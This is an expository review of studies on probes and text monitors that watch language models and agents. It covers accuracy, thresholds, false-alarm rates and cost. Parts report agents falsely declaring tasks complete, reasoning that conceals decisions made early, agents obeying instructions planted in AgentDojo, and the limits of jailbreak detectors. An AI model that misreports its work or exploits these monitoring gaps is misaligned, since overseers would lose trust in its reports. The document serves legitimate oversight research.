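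| Version | Step in the log | Success claimed in the log | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked | Yes | No | Changed |
| Worked, with claim | Yes | Yes | Changed |
| Not attempted | No | No | Unchanged |
| Failed | Yes | No | Unchanged |
| Failed, with claim | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |

The researchers trained probes to predict whether the step had taken effect and tested them on apps that were not in the training data. For the three decision models they studied most closely, which have 4 to 12 billion parameters, the probes had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.59 for a TF-IDF classifier.

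However, the text classifier read only the words on the screen, not the user's goal or the log. A Wi-Fi switch that is off could mean success or failure depending on what the user wanted, so nobody could judge reliably from the screen alone. The lack of the goal and the log may explain much of the gap.

The log would have helped a text classifier in another way. All the successful versions have the step in the log, but one of the three unsuccessful versions doesn't. A classifier that only checked for the step in the log would rank a success above that version and tie it with the other two, for an AUROC of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.5, or about 0.67. That is well above the text classifier's 0.59 and also above the 0.62 to 0.65 that probes reached on three smaller decision models.

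The best evidence comes from the versions in which the log claims success, because the log is then the same whether or not the step worked. The probes on the three larger models still had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.79 on these versions, so the models' hidden states must reflect something about whether the screen fits the goal. It is an open question whether a text monitor that read the goal, log and screen together would do as well.

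Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran the same test in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The probes were perfect in both, but so was a text classifier, because the failures are easy to see in the text. A failed action in ALFWorld returns the words "Nothing happens", and a failed click in WebShop leaves the option visibly unselected.

### Before and after the model reasons

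A probe's accuracy can depend on when it is applied. In *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak. Before the model began to reason, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664 ± 0.034, which was not clearly better than the 0.631 ± 0.053 of a classifier that used only the conversation's text. At the end of the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976, but comparing this with the text classifier's score would be unfair because the classifier had not been given the reasoning, which may well have stated the decision.

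The study also finetuned the model to decide immediately, without reasoning. A probe on the prompt's last hidden state then predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.997, while the text classifier scored 0.621 from the prompt's words. This gap matters less than it seems to, because the finetuned model's next token is its decision, and an operator could learn it by letting the model generate that one token.

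### Tool calls that the model doesn't need

Comparing a probe with the model's output raises different questions. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, studied models that use tools for tasks they could do without them. They built a benchmark, When2Tool, whose tasks range from simple sums and well-known facts to trillion-scale arithmetic and questions about invented events. They had each model attempt every task without tools and labelled the tasks it failed as needing a tool. The labels therefore depend on what each model can do, unlike GPT-4o's stakes labels, which depend only on the text.

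The researchers trained a linear probe for each of six Qwen and Llama models to predict whether a task needed a tool. They used 900 tasks and the hidden states of the prompt's last token from all layers. On 2,250 new tasks, the probes had AUROCs of 0.894 to 0.957. The models' own tool calls matched need much less closely. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B that tools were expensive, it used them less but also skipped calls it needed. Each call avoided on a hard task reduced accuracy about two and a half times as much as one avoided on an easy task.

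Sun and colleagues conclude that the models already know when they need tools but fail to act on this knowledge. The evidence that they fail to act on it is mixed. The default instructions didn't say that calls had a cost, so they didn't make it a mistake to use a calculator for an easy sum. In another condition, where the models had to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, mainly because it wrote that it would call a tool but didn't produce a valid call. The model failed to carry out its decision, but this doesn't show that it misjudged the task.

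It is also unclear what the probes detect. The main experiments don't compare them with a text classifier, which might also separate easy tasks from hard ones, since a sum in the trillions looks different from a small one. The probes did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones, because they still had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.91 within the medium level. But they may have learned which of the benchmark's 15 types of task each model tends to fail. A probe trained on When2Tool and applied without retraining to six sets of factual questions had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.80, so at least part of what it learned applies beyond the benchmark.

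The researchers used the probe on Qwen3-4B to choose how the model's reply began. When the probe predicted that no tool was needed, they started the reply with a sentence saying that the model could solve the task directly. Otherwise, they started it with one saying that the model needed a tool. With a threshold of 0.5, this reduced the average number of tool calls per task from 0.94 to 0.58, while accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 88.5%.

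### Asking the model to classify a request

Choo and colleagues gave each model written definitions of the three labels and four worked examples, then asked it to classify the same 920 requests. The models got all three labels right for only 54.4 to 69.5% of the requests, far below the probes.

| Question | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the request need outside information? | 97.3% | 78.8% |
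| Does it require processing? | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| Does it change something outside? | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| All three correct | 94.0% | 68.0% |

The gap almost disappears for the question about whether a request changes something outside the conversation, which is the question closest to the consequence of a tool call. The prompt included an explicit rule for this question, which was to go by the verbs in the request. Under that rule, a request to find a hotel changes nothing, even if the user probably intends to book it later.

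Whether a question needs outside information is more open to interpretation. The benchmark labels a question about a footballer's current club as needing it, but not a question about a chemical symbol. A model that can name the club without looking it up might reasonably give both questions the same label. The probes could learn the benchmark's convention from hundreds of examples, while the model had to infer it from a definition and four examples.

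### When the output follows the log

In *Claim Laundering*, when a phone action had failed but the log recorded a success, the three larger open decision models declared the task complete in 84 to 96% of cases. Their scores for declaring the task complete barely distinguished these cases from real successes, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61, while the probes reached 0.74 to 0.79.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured which part of the input affected the decision. In one 4-billion-parameter model, adding the attempted step to the log roughly tripled the probability of stopping (an increase of 1.10 in log probability). Changing the screen to show that the step had worked raised the probability by about 5% (0.05 in log probability). The false claims in these tests followed templates, but real logs can contain similar errors. When Qwen3.5-9B summarised 200 failed steps, 39% of its summaries reported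 success, even though the model had seen the unchanged screen.

To find out why the output ignored the screen, they used activation patching on the same model, which gives causal evidence that a probe's score does not. They replaced the hidden state at the point of decision with the one from a paired case. At layer 24 of 32, this reproduced 60% of the effect of changing the screen but only 25% of the effect of adding a claim to the log. By layer 30, it reproduced 62% of the claim's effect. This suggests that the screen influences the hidden state at the point of decision earlier than the log does, and that the log gains influence in the last layers.

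A model's score for stopping doesn't directly show whether the last step worked, so the researchers also asked the model a yes-or-no question about this. The question barely helped on phones, where the answers had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.60 to 0.62, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for the probes. In ALFWorld, where failures are explicit, the answers' balanced accuracy was 0.75 to 0.97.

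They also let agents attempt whole tasks, made some actions fail at random, and blocked decisions to stop, move on or buy when a monitor indicated that the last step had failed. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed.

| Monitor | Phone simulator | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 42.5% | 8.5% |
| Extra question | 83.2% | 61.2% | 7.0% |
| Probe | 82.4% | 61.2% | 13.5% |

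Asking the model worked as well as probing its hidden states in two of the three settings, although it required an extra question for each decision. In the third, WebShop, only the probe helped, and only after the researchers retrained it on cases from the agent itself. A probe trained on the constructed pairs blocked 95% of purchases, and the agent then completed 2.5% of its tasks.

### Decisions that come before the visible reasoning

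Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and operators can monitor this text for signs of trouble. But if a model settles on an answer before it starts to reason, the written reasoning may have little influence on the result. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such early decisions in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They trained probes on hidden states from just before the reasoning, during it and at its end to predict whether the model would call a tool.

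Just before the reasoning began, the probes had AUROCs above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The scores dropped early in the reasoning and rose to nearly 1 by the end. The decisions that the probes read at the start matched those at the end in more than 80% of cases. However, the scores from before the reasoning may partly reflect clues in the prompt. Some prompts offered no tools, and others offered tools that didn't fit the request, so a careful reader could often have predicted the outcome.

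Esakkiraja and colleagues then tested whether changing the hidden states would change the decision. They computed v, the average hidden state before tool calls minus the average before other responses, and replaced each hidden state x at one layer with

x′ = x + αv.

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative α pushes it away. The table shows how many of 100 decisions changed in each direction at the greatest strength, with reasoning turned on.

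| Model and benchmark | From a tool call to none | From none to a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the hidden states in general. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play a children's song, but the only available tool controlled the volume. Normally the model replied that it couldn't play music. With the added vector, it wrote in its reasoning that the tool didn't match the request, but then concluded that it should set the volume to 100.

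That example shows that written reasoning can justify a decision without mentioning its real cause. It is weaker evidence that the decision came before the reasoning, because the researchers added the vector both while the model was reading the prompt and while it was writing its reasoning. The vector could therefore have influenced the reasoning directly, not only through an early decision.

*Reasoning Theater*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares hidden states with visible reasoning more directly. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B and tried to predict each model's final answer at different points in its reasoning. They used three methods: a probe on the hidden states, an instruction that made the model answer immediately, and another language model that read the reasoning so far and guessed the final answer.

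On the easier questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer often revealed the final answer at the start of the reasoning, while the model reading the text needed to see more of it. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set that requires multi-step reasoning, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. Goodfire calls the early gap on the easier questions performative reasoning, and notes that the term doesn't imply an attempt to deceive. Training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, whether or not it shows when the model reached them.

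Forced answering works without access to hidden states. The early answer was missing from the written reasoning, but the model could produce it when asked, so an operator could find it by interrupting a copy of the model, although a probe uses less compute. For DeepSeek-R1, stopping the reasoning once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on the easier questions and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy.

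The probe's design mattered here too. An attention probe identified the final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all points in the reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens reached at most 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The last-token probe for high stakes had a similar weakness.

A model doesn't always decide before it reasons. In *Why2Speak*, a probe applied before the reasoning could barely predict the decision, and the content of the reasoning had some effect on the result. The paper compared cutting the reasoning short with replacing it with neutral text of the same length. Keeping the first half moved the decisions modestly back towards those the model made with its full reasoning. Visible reasoning is therefore an incomplete record, and how incomplete it is depends on the task. The problem is greatest when the model can answer without reasoning, so a monitor that reads only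 the reasoning may detect an agent's decision late.

### Whether unequal training explains the gap

When a probe outperforms the model's own answers, the comparison is often unequal because the probe has learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while the model has been given only a short instruction. The probe may therefore do better because of those examples rather than because the hidden states contain information that the model can't express.

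Choo and colleagues' results suggest that this is a large part of the explanation in their case. Their four examples could not illustrate all eight combinations of labels. The text classifiers had no access to the models' hidden states, but they trained on the same 1,600 requests as the probes and easily beat the models' own answers. For Llama, the best text classifier scored 86.0%, compared with 68.0% for the model's answers and 94.0% for the probe. Labelled examples and simple text features were therefore enough to close 18 of the 26 percentage points between the model's answers and the probe. For the other three models, they closed between 65% and 83% of the gap. Choo and colleagues acknowledge the unequal access and say that different prompts or training might enable the models to express the labels.

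A stricter check is to train the model's output on the same labels as the probe. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did this for one of their decision models, using 2,755 phone cases and adjusting a small set of added weights. They then tested it on new apps, using only cases whose log contained a claim of success. The output's AUROC for detecting failures rose from 0.50 to 0.84, compared with 0.74 for a probe on the original model. The share of failed steps that the model wrongly labeled as successful fell from 91% to 47%.

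The finetuned model still had the original problem in ALFWorld and WebShop, where it needed separate training. The probe also needed examples from each new setting, but far fewer. With only ten labelled phone episodes, a probe did better than the original model's output. In this study, the information was also available to the output, but hidden states had the advantage that a few labels were enough to extract it.

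Sun and colleagues got a different result when they finetuned Qwen3-4B on the 900 tasks they had used for the probe. Accuracy rose from 89.2% to 91.3%, but the average number of calls per task stayed about the same, at 0.95. With 6,000 training tasks, the average was 1.00. Unlike Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, they trained the model to imitate complete responses, including tool-call arguments and final answers, so only a small part of the training concerned the decision to use a tool. Sun and colleagues say other training objectives might work better.

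They also tried better ways of asking. One was to ask Qwen3-4B whether it could solve the task without tools, then use the probability it assigned to "No" in place of the probe's score, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. When each method used about 0.76 tool calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe, 87.1% with the question, and 85.6% with the model's initial probability of starting a tool call. The probe was still more accurate than the improved question, but by only about three percentage points. Some of that difference could be due to the probe's training on labelled examples, which the question didn't require.

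For high-stakes conversations, by contrast, the prompted Llama-3.3-70B ranked conversations better than probes on its own hidden states. This may be partly because "high stakes" has an ordinary meaning that a model can apply without learning a special convention, and partly because GPT-4o produced the labels by answering much the same question. The probes were also trained and tested on conversations from different sources, a change that hurt Tsatsos's probes as well, whereas prompting doesn't depend on a particular set of training examples. McKenzie and colleagues' method of scoring two fixed answers also avoids much of the poor prompting that may exaggerate the gaps in other studies.

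## From score to alarm: thresholds and false alarms

The prompted Llama-3.3-70B ranked conversations better than the probe did, but an operator also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. When McKenzie and colleagues set thresholds that allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best text monitor caught 55%. The prompted Llama-8B also caught more of them than the probes did at this false-alarm rate, despite its lower AUROC. The probes' detection rate was low on every test set except MT Samples, which contains doctors' reports.

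McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the text monitors could work alone if false alarms directly affected users. They consider false-positive rates of 20 to 40% reasonable if an alarm only triggers a further check. The probes catch substantially more high-stakes conversations at those rates.

### When most alarms are false

Half of the conversations in each test set are high stakes, but the share may be much smaller in ordinary traffic. Suppose that 10,000 of a million conversations, or 1%, are high stakes. A probe that catches 43% of them at a false-positive rate of 1% finds 4,300 and misses 5,700. It also raises 9,900 false alarms on the 990,000 low-stakes conversations, so about 30% of its 14,200 alarms are correct. The best text monitor would find 5,500 high-stakes conversations and raise the same number of false alarms, so about 36% of its alarms would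 be correct.

In general, if a share π of conversations is high stakes, the monitor catches a share T of them, and its false-positive rate is F, the share of alarms that are right is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

The table applies this formula to the same probe and a million conversations.

| High-stakes share | Real cases caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the test sets) | 215,000 | 5,000 | 98% |
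| 10% | 43,000 | 9,000 | 83% |
| 1% | 4,300 | 9,900 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 430 | 9,990 | 4% |

The same probe could therefore suit a medical chatbot but overwhelm the reviewers of a general-purpose one. If 1% of conversations are high-stakes, a probe with a 20% false-positive rate would raise 198,000 false alarms per million conversations. Even if it caught every real case, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct. These figures may be optimistic, because the test sets leave out ambiguous conversations.

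### How AUROC relates to detection

A detection rate of 43% may look surprisingly low for a probe with an AUROC of about 0.916, but it is roughly what one should expect. Tsatsos uses a standard formula for the case in which the scores of the two classes follow bell curves with the same spread. If the centers of the curves are d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.916 corresponds to a d of about 1.95. To keep the false-positive rate at 1%, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the center of the low-stakes scores, and the share of high-stakes scores above it is Φ(1.95 − 2.33), or about 35%. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the share is about 62%. To catch 90% of cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, a monitor would need an AUROC of about 0.995.

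Real scores can be far from bell-shaped. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One detector compares a prompt's hidden states with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts. It had an AUROC of 0.942 for one family of attacks on Llama-2-7B. The formula predicts that it should catch about 70% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, but it caught 11%. Lowering the threshold slightly raised the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%, and the detector then caught all of them. The attack prompts in this family shared the same underlying request, and their scores were evidently so close together that a small change in the threshold determined whether the detector caught very few or nearly all of them.

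### Calibration

A probe's score may not be a calibrated probability, even though it looks like one. A monitor is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the conversations it scores at 0.8 are high stakes. The stakes probes that McKenzie and colleagues trained were not fully calibrated, because they understated the stakes relative to GPT-4o's ratings. Calibration was worst on the Mental Health and MTS Dialog datasets, probably because of the small number of conversations. Most of the text monitors were also poorly calibrated.

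Poor calibration doesn't affect AUROC, because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, and halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged. But poor calibration can make a threshold of 0.5 miss real cases, as may have happened on ToolACE.

Standard ways to convert scores into better probabilities include Platt scaling, which fits a new sigmoid function to the scores, and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) applied both to probes that predict whether a model's medical answers are correct. The study fitted each method on one half of a held-out set and measured the remaining error on the other, because testing on the data used for fitting would underestimate the error.

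A score's calibration depends on how common high-stakes conversations are. On a balanced test set, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a conversation is high stakes. If only 1% of real traffic is high stakes, and each class otherwise looks the same as in the test set, the same score means odds of 1 to 11 (9 × 1/99), or a probability of about 8%.

### Thresholds that fail on new data

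An operator can run the monitor on harmless examples and choose a threshold that only 5% of them exceed. This works even if the scores are not accurate probabilities, but the false-positive rate will stay near 5% only if later harmless traffic resembles those examples.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with linear probes on four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set each threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied it to harmless prompts from real users. The false-positive rate was 12 to 20% on prompts from the ToxicChat collection and 15 to 26% on those from WildChat. The probes had been trained with other Dolly prompts as harmless examples, which may explain why Dolly prompts scored low and led to low thresholds.

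Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat brought the false-positive rate back to about 5% or less, but average detection across twelve families of attacks fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. Much of the earlier detection had depended on thresholds that were too low for real users. With the false-positive rate limited to 1%, the probes detected only 19–42% of attacks, although their average AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.95.

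A threshold can also become too strict. One that Tsatsos set, which caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, which received lower scores. Changing the monitored model can have a similar effect. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports on probes designed to work on more than one model. At a false-positive rate of 10%, they caught 82.0% of the harmful cases in one dataset on the original model and 55.4% on another model, a larger drop than the one in AUROC.

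Text monitors also have this problem. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a monitor that measured text similarity raised no alarms on 192 harmless calibration cases for either of two models. On 192 new harmless cases with different templates and formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's.

### How false alarms add up over a task

An agent may take dozens of steps on one task, so a monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao argues that researchers should count false alarms per task, because an alarm at any step can stop the agent or call in a reviewer.

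Suppose that each check of a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others. The chance that one check raises no alarm is 0.95, so the chance that ten checks raise none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is 64%. To keep that chance at 5% for a ten-step task with one check per step, the operator would have to reduce the rate for each check to about 0.5%.

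Checks on the same task are rarely independent, since an unusual but harmless request may look suspicious at every step. With a 5% false alarm rate at each of ten steps, the rate per task can range from 5%, if the same tasks set off an alarm every time, to 50%, if no task has more than one false alarm. An operator therefore can't work out the rate per task from the rate per step alone. Gao instead sets the threshold using the highest score from each harmless task.

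### How many harmless cases a guarantee needs

Even if none of 20 harmless cases triggers an alarm, the true false-positive rate could be well above 5%. Gao accepts a threshold only with 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit, which requires a minimum number of cases.

The strictest threshold that the data can supply is the highest score among m harmless cases, with an alarm only for scores above it. This threshold is too low if more than 5% of all harmless cases would exceed it. That can happen only if all m cases happened to come from the lower 95% of scores. Each case does so with probability 0.95, so for independent cases the probability that all of them do is 0.95^m. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05:

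0.95^m ≤ 0.05, which gives m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

The operator therefore needs at least 59 harmless cases. A limit of 10% requires 29, and a limit of 1%, the rate McKenzie and colleagues reported, requires 299. With more cases, the operator can lower the threshold to the second- or third-highest score and catch more high-stakes conversations. Even with enough cases to set a threshold, the monitor may still catch none.

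*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) states this rule for classifiers in general. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives a medical example in which researchers needed 59 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer, but had only 31. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that 25 cases were too few to certify a 10% limit even for a threshold that produced no errors.

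The guarantee also requires that the calibration cases be independent and come from the same source as later traffic. Ten runs of one task therefore count as one case, and a threshold calibrated on Dolly prompts has no guarantee on ToxicChat, however many prompts are used.

### The audit on high-stakes conversations

Gao applied these rules to four datasets, with limits of 5% and 10% on false alarms. The first dataset comes from McKenzie and colleagues' study and supplied 69 harmless cases for setting thresholds. The reported test rates are all multiples of 1/302, and Gao grouped the inputs by medical specialty to estimate uncertainty. Both details match MT Samples, a set of doctors' reports with 302 low-stakes conversations among its 604 test conversations, so the results probably concern only that set. It is also the only test set on which McKenzie and colleagues' probes also did well at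 a 1% false-positive rate.

The text monitor in this comparison was a word-based classifier. The table gives the share of high-stakes cases that each monitor caught and the share of low-stakes cases that it actually flagged.

| Monitor | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | False alarms, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit | False alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.940 | 38% | 0.3% | 67% | 5.0% |
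| Hidden states | 0.945 | 50% | 1.0% | 65% | 2.0% |
| Both | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |

The combined monitor achieved the AUROC of 0.957 and the detection rates of 64% and 74%. Adding hidden states to word counts raised detection by 26 percentage points at the 5% limit (95% confidence interval 15 to 43). At the 10% limit the gain was 8 points, and the interval included zero. Hidden states alone were not clearly better than word counts at either limit. The gain from combining them may be partly because word counts are a weak baseline.

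The monitors also raised far fewer false alarms than the limits allowed. With only 69 harmless cases, the threshold for the 5% limit had to be the highest of their scores, which on average only about 1 in 70 new harmless cases would exceed. The combined monitor caught 64% of high-stakes cases while flagging 2 of 302 low-stakes ones, so 64% is its detection rate at a false-positive rate below 1%. With several hundred harmless cases, the operator could certify a lower threshold and would probably catch more.

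### Predicting refusals

In the second dataset, the monitors predict, before Llama-3.2-3B has written anything, whether it will refuse a request. Gao used a stronger text monitor here that combined features of the wording with three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Of the 969 test requests, 207 also appeared in the training data, so the results for the other 762 are more reliable.

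On these new requests, the text monitor caught 62.3% of refusals at the 5% limit. Adding hidden states raised this to 70.6%, a gain of 8.3 points (confidence interval 4.9 to 11.7), and reduced the actual false-alarm rate from 3.3% to 2.1%. Hidden states alone did as well as the combination at this limit. At the 10% limit, adding hidden states raised detection from 74.0% to 77.4%. These results are better evidence for probes than the medical reports, because the text monitor included another language model's judgement. But the label is the probed model's own behavior, which is harder to predict from text than the stakes of a conversation.

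The refusal data also show that raising AUROC can be the wrong goal. In an exploratory test on all 969 requests, Gao trained a monitor to rank cases well only at false-positive rates from 0 to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. The method doesn't reliably help, because a version aimed at the 5% limit reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

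### Attacked agents

The third dataset uses AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions on which a word-based classifier had matched Sinha's probe. Gao ran Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each case and read its hidden states at the first step after it had seen the planted instructions. An attempt was labeled unsafe if the agent went on to carry out those instructions, and safe otherwise. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of its safe attempts, and as caught if the monitor flagged any of its unsafe ones. Of the 82 test cases, 75 had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both.

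| Monitor | Caught, 5% limit | False alarms, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit | False alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 of 38 | 2 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 |
| Last hidden state | 2 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 20 of 38 | 14 of 75 |
| Text and last hidden state | 1 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 |
| Average hidden state | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 | 0 of 75 |

The monitor that averaged hidden states, which Gao had planned as a secondary analysis, had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% false-positive limit. The main probe, which read only the last hidden state, had an AUROC of 0.80 for whole cases and caught two. The averaging monitor also raised no false alarms, so its threshold was stricter than these test cases required. The result shows that a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss every unsafe case at a given threshold,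 but it doesn't show what this monitor would catch at an actual false-positive rate of 5%.

At the 10% limit, the first three monitors caught more than half of the unsafe cases, but their false-alarm rates were 19 to 20%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, the main probe would have had only about a 0.2% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms. The two sets involved different user tasks, which alone may have been enough to break the guarantee. Adding hidden states to the text monitor did not improve it at either limit.

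The results depended on what counts as a case. When Gao reanalysed the data using only the first attempt at each case, the text monitor's catch rate at the 5% limit rose from 5% to 36% (5 of 14 unsafe cases). Results also differed between parts of the benchmark. At the 5% limit, every case a monitor caught involved Slack, a workplace chat program, and so did both of the text monitor's false alarms. The text monitor's false-alarm rate was 14% on Slack cases and under 3% overall.

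### Too few cases to set a threshold

The fourth dataset, ST-WebAgentBench, tests agents that operate websites, in this case software for managing customer relations. Before each action, the monitors predicted whether the agent would fail its task. The probe had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.850 for the text monitor, but combining the two did not clearly improve on the text monitor alone.

Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates for calibration but needed 29 for the 10% limit and 59 for the 5% limit, so the audit set no threshold. A monitor without a threshold raises no false alarms, and Gao warns against counting that as a success. The test runs contained 2,237 browser actions, but actions taken on the same task are not independent.

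This shortage is easier to fix in deployment than in a benchmark. An operator with live traffic can collect and label hundreds of independent harmless tasks, and repeat this when the traffic changes. More harmless cases would not help with the high-stakes and refusal data if many real cases score in the same range as harmless ones.

### The pass mark and the audit's limits

Before looking at detection rates, Gao required a monitor to catch at least 80% of cases at both false-alarm limits. None did, including the text monitors. The test is strict, especially with certified thresholds that allow far fewer false alarms than the limit. An operator who uses alarms only to choose conversations for a cheap second check might be satisfied with a 64% detection rate, while one who relies on a probe to stop an agent from leaking patient records might find 80% too low.

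Both agent tests used one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. The AgentDojo test covered a single type of attack and had 38 unsafe cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance. The analyses of high-stakes conversations and refusals were retrospective because earlier results on those datasets were already known. Gao also didn't measure the burden of reviewing alarms or of blocking harmless actions, and choosing the best threshold requires knowing both.

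In Gao's audit, hidden states substantially improved detection at low false-alarm rates in two of the four settings, high-stakes conversations and refusals, although the high-stakes comparison was only with words. They gave no clear improvement over the text monitor in the two agent settings. The audit therefore supports adding a probe to an existing text monitor for chat more than it supports letting a probe alone decide when to stop an agent.

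## Running probes on all traffic: cost, two-stage monitoring and deployed systems

No monitor in Gao's audit caught 80% of real cases while keeping false alarms low. A monitor that weak can still be useful if it takes little enough compute to run on every conversation and is used only to select which ones a stronger monitor should check. McKenzie and colleagues tested this arrangement with their stakes probes, and Google and Anthropic have since deployed probes for detecting misuse.

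### What a probe costs

McKenzie and colleagues estimated how many arithmetic operations each monitor needs to process a conversation of S tokens. For text monitors from the Llama family, they used the formula

S (2N + 2mdS),

where N is the number of parameters, m the number of layers and d the length of a hidden state. The first term reflects one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token. The second covers the work of relating each token to the others, which grows with the length of the conversation. For Llama-8B, with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the formula gives

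1.6 × 10¹⁰ S + 262,144 S².

The two terms are equal at about 61,000 tokens. No conversation in the study is longer than 4,000 tokens, so the researchers ignored the second term and counted 16 billion operations per token.

An attention probe on Llama-70B computes two weighted sums of 8,192 numbers for each token. The study counts this as 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 operations, about a millionth of what the 8B monitor needs. This somewhat overstates the probe's advantage, because the study counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations for text monitors but apparently as one for probes. If both are counted the same way, the 8B monitor needs about half a million times as many operations as the probe.

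The table applies the study's figures to a conversation of 300 tokens and compares each monitor with the 70-billion-parameter model that it monitors.

| Monitor | Operations | Share of the monitored model's own compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 4.9 million | 0.00001% |
| Llama-8B | 4.8 trillion | 11% |
| Prompted Llama-70B | 42 trillion | 100% |

An operator could run a hundred probes for different properties and still use less than a thousandth of the compute of one 8B monitor. These figures exclude training and assume that the prompted Llama-70B has to reread the whole conversation because its instructions come in a different format. An operator could avoid most of that work by adding a question about the stakes to the end of the conversation, but the researchers didn't test how this would affect accuracy.

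Giving a text monitor more compute doesn't always improve it. McKenzie and colleagues also let the prompted monitors reason in writing before they answered, which is slow because they generate the reasoning one token at a time. This raised the average AUROC of Gemma-12B from 0.908 to 0.959 but lowered that of Llama-70B from 0.970 to 0.928. Llama-1B failed to give a valid answer 77% of the time.

### When the hidden states are not free

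The cost estimate for probes assumes that the monitored model has already computed the hidden states and that the operator can read them. A company that uses a closed model over the internet usually receives only the text. It could run an open model on each conversation and probe that model instead, but it would have to pay to run it.

In that case a probe loses most of its computational advantage. A probe on Llama-8B needs the same 16 billion operations per token as a text monitor built on that model, or perhaps half as many if computation stops at the layer the probe reads. The finetuned Llama-8B tended to outperform even the probes on Llama-70B, so it is the better choice for detecting stakes alone. Probes could still save money if the company wants to detect many properties, because the probes can all read the same hidden states.

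The hidden states of a separate model reflect how that model processes the conversation, so they are less likely to help predict labels that depend on the monitored model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

### Monitors that reuse part of the model

Some designs need more compute than a probe but much less than a separate monitor. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested several of these designs for detecting requests about biological weapons. They trained their monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and compared them with separate classifiers of several sizes.

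One design, the suffix probe, adds a question to the end of the prompt about whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, then reads the hidden state at the last token. The question makes that hidden state more likely to contain the relevant information. This might also help detect high-stakes conversations, where the last-token probe did badly, but McKenzie and colleagues didn't try it. Another design retrains a copy of the model's final layer as a classifier and leaves the original model unchanged.

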